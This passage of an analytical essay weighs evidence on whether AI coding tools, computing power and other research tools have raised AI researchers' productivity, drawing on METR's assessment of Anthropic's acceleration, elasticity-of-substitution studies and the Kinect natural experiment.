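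The formula assumes a particular balance between code and other work, but changing that assumption makes little difference to the estimated rise in research output. If extra code is of little use without more thinking and planning, researchers will cut back on coding and spend the time on other things. To have produced eight times as much code in, say, 17% of their time, they must have become about 23 times as fast at coding, which would have freed enough time for other work to raise research output 2.75-fold. If code is a good substitute for other work, they might now spend 95% of their time coding, but they would need to be only 4.2 times as fast, and research output would rise 3.07-fold.

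The estimate is more sensitive to the share of time spent coding. Kwa chose half because it was roughly the median answer among the people he asked. If the true share is 30%, the formula gives 1.9 instead of 2.8. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, recommend that companies track how researchers spend their time, which would help establish the true share.

The code may also be worth less than it used to be. If AI mostly speeds up unimportant code, Kwa's estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. If the new code is also 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, as in the 2025 trial, the range is about 1.8 to 2.1. Researchers may also be writing code they don't need. Kwa mentions a tool a colleague built to display the dependencies between a project's tasks, and suspects that some people write more code just because doing it with AI is fun.

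On the other hand, these estimates assume that AI helps only with code. If it made other work 1.3 times as fast, the main estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. Kwa settles on about 2.5 for the gain from coding assistants alone, but notes that others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

More output per researcher doesn't translate fully into faster progress, because experiments also need computing power. Kwa cites a suggestion by Ryan Greenblatt that the pace of progress is roughly proportional to

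(researchers' output)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45

If computing power stayed fixed, researchers who produced 2.83 times as much would make progress only 1.77 times as fast, and they would need to produce about 3.5 times as much to double the pace. This may be why Anthropic said in April 2026 that AI was still "well short of" doubling the pace of its progress, even though its engineers were producing several times as much code.

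### Twice the pace at Anthropic

METR staff later worked at Anthropic for more than eleven weeks between August and October 2026, interviewing employees about fifteen times and reviewing internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

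Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, that score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. This is a much smaller change than the sevenfold speed-up in pretraining loss at OpenAI, but the index reflects more of what the finished models can do.

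When METR included models from every developer, the speed-up was only 1.4-fold. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later gains. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do.

METR guesses that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, though it thinks other factors probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. If the pace doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2 times the old rate, so AI would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Greenblatt's formula gives almost exactly the same figure for Kwa's central estimate of 2.5, but both figures depend on guesses, so the match may be luck.

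Outsiders can't check much of this. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations remain uncertain about it.

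A company that progresses twice as fast also may not be making more progress per researcher. The midpoints of METR's two periods are about 15 months apart. If we treat equal rises in the index as equal progress, progress per researcher rose only if the number of researchers grew by less than about 75% a year over that time. If Anthropic's research staff grew 2- to 3-fold a year, as total staff at the leading AI companies did between 2023 and 2025, progress per researcher fell by between a sixth and a half, even with AI doing a large part of the work. If the research staff grew by only 50% a year, progress per researcher rose by about a fifth.

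## Did better tools raise productivity or only offset rising difficulty?

Better tools probably made individual researchers faster, but measured progress per researcher still fell for most of the period since 2012, so other changes must have outweighed the gain. Nobody has measured how large the effects of those changes were. Figures for output and headcount show only the combined effect of better tools, more computing power, harder problems, more duplicated work and a different mix of researchers.

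Suppose, for illustration, that output per researcher fell by 10% a year for ten years, while better tools doubled each researcher's speed over the same period. Doubling in ten years means growth of about 7.2% a year. Since 0.9 ÷ 1.072 = 0.84, other forces must have cut output per researcher by about 16% a year. After ten years, each researcher would produce 35% as much as at the start, compared with 17% without the better tools.

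The 16% figure depends on the assumption that the tools made everyone twice as fast. The other forces cut productivity by 10% a year if the tools had no effect, and by 29% a year if the tools made everyone ten times as fast. The table shows three hypothetical fields in which productivity per head falls by the same amount over ten years. Each number is a multiplier, so 0.5 means the change halved productivity.

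| | Tools | Computing | Duplicated work | Mix of researchers | Harder problems | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field A | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Field B | 1 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.35 |
| Field C | 5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.35 |

In field B the tools had no effect and the problems got no harder, while in field C the tools were very good but the problems became ten times as hard. We would have to measure at least four of the five changes separately to tell these fields apart.

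### How much did computing contribute?

Computing is the easiest of the five to measure, because many papers report enough detail to estimate it. In *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson analysed 136 computer vision experiments, 96 on labelling images and 40 on finding objects in them. For each, they estimated the computing used, the team's abilities, and how much the result improved on the models other researchers then used as baselines. They measured improvement in log odds.

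A neural network trained on 49,251 machine learning papers provided the estimates of each team's abilities, or "human capital". It used the authors' track records to predict each paper's citations and the standing of the journal or conference that published it. To do so, it first reduced those track records to a single number, the measure of human capital. This number predicted the outcomes four to five times as well as the authors' past papers or citations did. But it has no natural unit, so doubling a team's human capital isn't the same as doubling its size.

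The results are elasticities, the percentage by which progress rises when an input rises by 1%. The elasticity was 0.145 to 0.176 for computing and 0.278 to 0.298 for human capital. Doubling the computing in an experiment was therefore associated with 11% to 13% more progress, and doubling the human capital with 21% to 23% more.

Even small returns like these add up when computing grows enormously. Besiroglu and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing used to train milestone models doubled about every six months, which is roughly a millionfold increase in ten years. At their elasticities, that increase would make each experiment yield 7 to 11 times as much progress. The computing used in ordinary experiments surely grew less, but even a thousandfold increase would nearly triple the progress from each one.

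The study can't separate tools from difficulty, however, because it compares experiments only with others from the same year. That is sensible, since a researcher in 2014 couldn't use ideas from 2019. But anything that affects every experiment in a year goes into a single yearly adjustment. If PyTorch helped everyone in 2018 and harder problems held everyone back, the adjustment contains only their net effect.

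The computing estimate could also be too high. Groups with a lot of computing may have better engineers or more time, and publication records may not fully reflect those advantages.

### Is a steady level of productivity plausible?

Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, tried to explain the output of the whole field with one equation:

output = A × (computing)^0.2 × (researchers)^0.8

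A is productivity, which covers everything that affects output apart from the amount of computing and the number of people. Douglas and Verstyuk assume that it varies from year to year but has no trend. They took the weight of 0.2 from American national accounts instead of fitting it to AI data. Pay makes up about 80% of the value added by the scientific research industry, and in a competitive market an input's share of income should match its weight in production.

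Dividing both sides by the number of researchers gives:

output per researcher = A × (computing per researcher)^0.2

With a weight of 0.2 on computing, a thousandfold rise in computing per researcher raises output per researcher only about fourfold (1,000^0.2 = 3.98). But Besiroglu and colleagues' combined results for the two vision tasks imply that deep learning researchers should spend 34% to 37% of their budget on computing. With weights that high, the same rise would increase output per researcher 11- to 13-fold.

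Douglas and Verstyuk compared the equation with papers, patents, several individual benchmarks and their own new index. The index combines 8,858 pairings of a task with a dataset, though only 1,106 of them had ten or more results. The equation fits papers and patents reasonably well over several decades. Computing doubled about every two years, so with a weight of 0.2 it would double output about every ten years even if the number of researchers stayed the same. Papers and patents did double about every ten years.

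The assumption of steady productivity looks doubtful for the most recent decade. Papers and patents mostly fell below the equation's predictions, while benchmark results rose above them. The index doubled every 2.5 to 3 years. Taken at face value, these gaps between predictions and results mean that researchers became less productive at writing papers and more productive at improving models, which contradicts the evidence that benchmark progress per researcher fell.

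The conflict probably comes from the choice of inputs. Douglas and Verstyuk counted American computer scientists and systems analysts, whose number has grown slowly since 2000, and the computing power of the whole American economy. By contrast, the number of AI authors on arXiv grew about 46-fold in 13 years. The table shows how A must have changed for the index to double every 2.5 to 3 years, with a slower and a faster growth rate for each input.

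| Growth in computing | Growth in researchers | Implied yearly change in A |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 2 years | None | +18% to +23% |
| Doubles every 6 months | None | −5% to 0% |
| Doubles every 2 years | 46-fold in 13 years | −7% to −3% |
| Doubles every 6 months | 46-fold in 13 years | −25% to −21% |

The same index can therefore imply that productivity is rising or falling rapidly. The rows that count AI authors are more relevant to AI researchers' productivity, and A falls in both. The bottom row probably overstates the fall, because computing grew faster in milestone models than in typical research.

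Douglas and Verstyuk accept that the computing devoted to AI probably grew faster than they assumed. The revenue of Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, rose from 3% of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022. They also say A might be growing exponentially. Their index rises faster when researchers break records on many benchmarks relative to the number introduced in the past year, so its doubling time partly reflects how quickly people create new benchmarks.

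### Can computing replace researchers?

A shortage of computing power can look like rising difficulty. Suppose a company has 100 researchers and enough chips for 100 experiments a month. It hires another 100 researchers but buys no chips. If extra thinking can't make up for the lack of extra experiments, total progress stays the same and progress per researcher halves, although ideas are no harder to find. A tool that doubled everyone's coding speed wouldn't increase progress either.

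Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily computing and people can replace each other. It is the percentage by which companies increase their computing per employee when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing. A value above 1 means they can do so fairly easily, and a value of 0 means a company needs them in fixed proportions.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated how easily computing can replace people, using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became far cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. The paper's simpler model gave an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which suggests that computing replaces people easily.

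But models also grew, so a realistic experiment needed more computing. When Whitfill and Wu counted how many experiments a company could run at the scale of the largest models, they estimated an elasticity of −0.10. Their theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. By this measure, extra researchers add almost nothing without extra experiments.

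Both results are based on little data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training. They based this on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. The assumption keeps the number of large-scale experiments constant over time, and they warn that it could make the estimate of −0.10 badly wrong. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues cite a different estimate for OpenAI in the same year, with 90% of R&D computing going to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would distort the result only if the true ratio changed over time.

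The higher estimate also depends on how computing prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used a different method, it fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below 1. Besiroglu and colleagues got values close to 1 for individual vision experiments. A paper by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, describes Whitfill and Wu's findings as inconclusive.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues treat computing as part of research effort, alongside people. They estimate that staff, experimental computing and algorithmic efficiency each roughly tripled every year, which gives returns to research of about 1. This estimate is useful for forecasting, but it doesn't show how much of the progress came from people.

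### Are the problems really harder?

Economists often explain rising difficulty by the "burden of knowledge", the idea that as a field's knowledge grows, newcomers must learn more before they can add to it. Researchers can cope by specialising and working in larger teams, and we would expect their papers to draw on more earlier work. Consistent with this, AI papers' author lists and reference lists have both grown much longer.

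However, changing norms and easier searching could make teams and reference lists grow even if newcomers needed to learn no more than before. If students need more papers to get a job, they have a reason to help with each other's projects and share the credit. Reviewers may ask for more citations, and search engines make earlier work easier to find.

If researchers were publishing their first papers later in life or moving between subfields less often, that would be stronger evidence, because norms about authorship and citation would not easily explain either change. Comparing only first-time authors would also help, because established researchers may collaborate and cite more than beginners do.

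Newcomers have entered the field quickly, which is some evidence against a heavy burden of knowledge. But many joined large teams, where a person can contribute while knowing only one part of the work, as the burden-of-knowledge theory would predict.

Tools can also reduce how much a researcher has to learn. There is more to know about machine learning than there was in 2012, but frameworks now contain part of that knowledge, so a researcher today may not need to learn more than one did then.

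Duplicated work is hard to distinguish from rising difficulty. If the share of experiments that succeed falls from one in 10 to one in 20, the problems may be harder, or half of the experiments may be repeating failures that nobody published. Karl and colleagues compare a field that does not publish its failures to a learning algorithm that never receives negative feedback.

A fall in researchers' average ability could have a similar effect. Ekerdt and Wu cite Danish research which found that the average IQ of new PhD students dropped substantially as PhD places expanded after 2002. Their own estimates imply that the average ability of American researchers fell by about 1.2% a year. Machine learning expanded much faster than American research as a whole, but the average ability of its researchers would also have had to fall much faster to explain most of a 16% yearly decline.

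### The case that tools helped and newcomers hide it

On this view, tools made each researcher more productive, but the field took in so many less productive newcomers that the average didn't rise. The publication data fit this well, since continuing authors raised their output between 2021 and 2025 while the average barely changed.

The best causal evidence comes from Kinect, a motion sensor that Microsoft launched in November 2010 for its Xbox games console. Hackers soon released free software that let it work with other devices. Researchers who studied movement had previously written complex programs to extract three-dimensional motion from cameras, and the cheap sensor now did much of this for them. Because nobody had planned it as a research tool, its arrival was close to a natural experiment.

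*Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers' Trajectories* (Furman and Teodoridis, 2020) compared researchers' publications in the four years before and after the launch with those of similar researchers in computer science and electrical engineering. The table gives the average number of papers per person per year.

| | Before Kinect | After Kinect |
|---|---|---|
| Already worked on motion sensing | 1.18 | 1.25 |
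| Similar researchers | 1.21 | 1.15 |
| New to motion sensing | 1.07 | 1.68 |
| Similar researchers | 1.09 | 1.02 |

After statistical adjustments, output rose by 9% for people already in the area and by 65% for people from outside it, relative to the comparison groups. Both groups also gained when papers are weighted by citations, so the extra papers weren't simply worse ones. These counts give each co-author full credit for a paper, but the number of new co-authors per paper rose by about as much in the comparison groups, so there is no obvious sign that shared credit explains the difference.

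A 9% gain from one tool is large. Eight tools with the same effect, received over a decade, would roughly double a researcher's output.

The 65% is less convincing. The outside group included only 9,590 of the roughly 170,000 people who hadn't worked on motion sensing, so its members had probably chosen to enter the area. Someone with the time and money to start a new line of research may be about to publish more anyway. The group's output outside motion sensing also rose, which could mean the tool freed up their time or they were already becoming more productive.

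Kinect may also have raised output by opening up new research problems that were easy to solve. Once motion data were inexpensive to collect, researchers could apply them to robotics, virtual reality or medical diagnosis. Furman and Teodoridis describe one researcher who moved from working on sound waves to using audio and video to detect seizures in infants. So a tool can make research problems easier as well as speed up work, but the early gains may fade as researchers use up the new opportunities.

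Newcomers can't explain the evidence on measured progress, however, because they can lower average output but don't normally lower the total. In computer vision, research effort rose about tenfold with no visible increase in the rate of improvement. If the field had grown from 100 researchers to 1,000, and the original 100 had become twice as productive at improving models, the rate of improvement would have at least doubled even if the 900 newcomers had achieved nothing.

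Someone who holds this view could reply that newcomers used up scarce computing power or took experienced researchers away from their own work. Experienced researchers may also have moved to problems that the benchmarks didn't cover. If none of this happened, the tools must have helped experienced researchers publish without helping them make faster progress.

### The case that tools only offset the other forces

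The strongest evidence for this view is that total progress in computer vision held steady even though researchers there gained better tools, faster chips and more colleagues. The more the tools helped, the stronger the forces offsetting them must have been. For example, if computing alone had made each researcher 2.7 times as productive and tools had doubled that, other forces must have cut progress per researcher 54-fold to produce the tenfold fall that we observe.

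This view is fairly easy to reconcile with Kinect, because a tool can help one group of researchers without raising productivity across the field. It is harder to reconcile with the doubling of Anthropic's pace in 2026, unless staff numbers grew quickly enough to cancel the gain per person.

It also makes the paper counts look like a coincidence. Fractional output in computer science fell only slightly in 13 years. If tools greatly increased what people could do, and difficulty grew for unrelated reasons, it would be surprising if the two nearly cancelled.

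A better explanation may be that tools raised the amount of work expected in a paper. Suppose a typical paper in 2012 needed ten experiments, and tools then let researchers run experiments twice as fast. If reviewers came to expect 20 experiments, papers per researcher would stay the same, even though each researcher did twice as much research and the problems were no harder. The balance wouldn't be a coincidence, because reviewers would have raised the standard in response to the tools.

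There are reasons to think reviewers do behave like this. *Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (2026) argues that reviewers often take complexity and scale as signs of depth, so large models and elaborate training methods seem more serious than a simple test of an idea. Researchers are then at a disadvantage if they test an idea without large experiments. Authors also do work that was once unusual, such as preparing code for release.

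Reviewers' rising expectations would explain steady paper counts much better than slow benchmark progress, because a model's accuracy doesn't depend on how many experiments reviewers want. The extra experiments could still slow progress if they leave researchers less time for new methods. To see how far expectations have risen, someone could count the experiments, datasets and comparisons in random samples of papers from 2012 and 2024.

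### The case that the data can't tell

Researchers, computing, tools and model quality all improved together, so the overall trends fit many explanations. In the calculation based on Douglas and Verstyuk's index, the yearly trend in productivity ranged from a rise of about 20% to a fall of more than 20%, depending on which reasonable input was chosen. A more precise index would not settle which trend is right.

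METR's trial of AI assistants directly measured a tool's effect, and the Kinect study came close. The steady rate of progress in vision makes it unlikely that researchers became much more productive at improving models while the problems stayed equally hard. The data are too weak to show how much of the decline came from harder problems and how much from crowding, or how much tools offset it.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues suggest experiments in which a company gives teams randomly chosen numbers of researchers and amounts of computing, then compares their progress. Because this would be expensive, they suggest using AI agents in place of some of the people. Companies would also need to publish how they divide their computing. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI models for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, but outsiders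 have almost no figures for what AI companies spend on this.

The easiest option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Their answers would be guesses, and the developers in METR's trial guessed wrong about their own speed. Still, if managers consistently said that doubling researchers would add 10% to progress and doubling computing power would add 60%, that would suggest progress per researcher had fallen largely because researchers lacked computing power.
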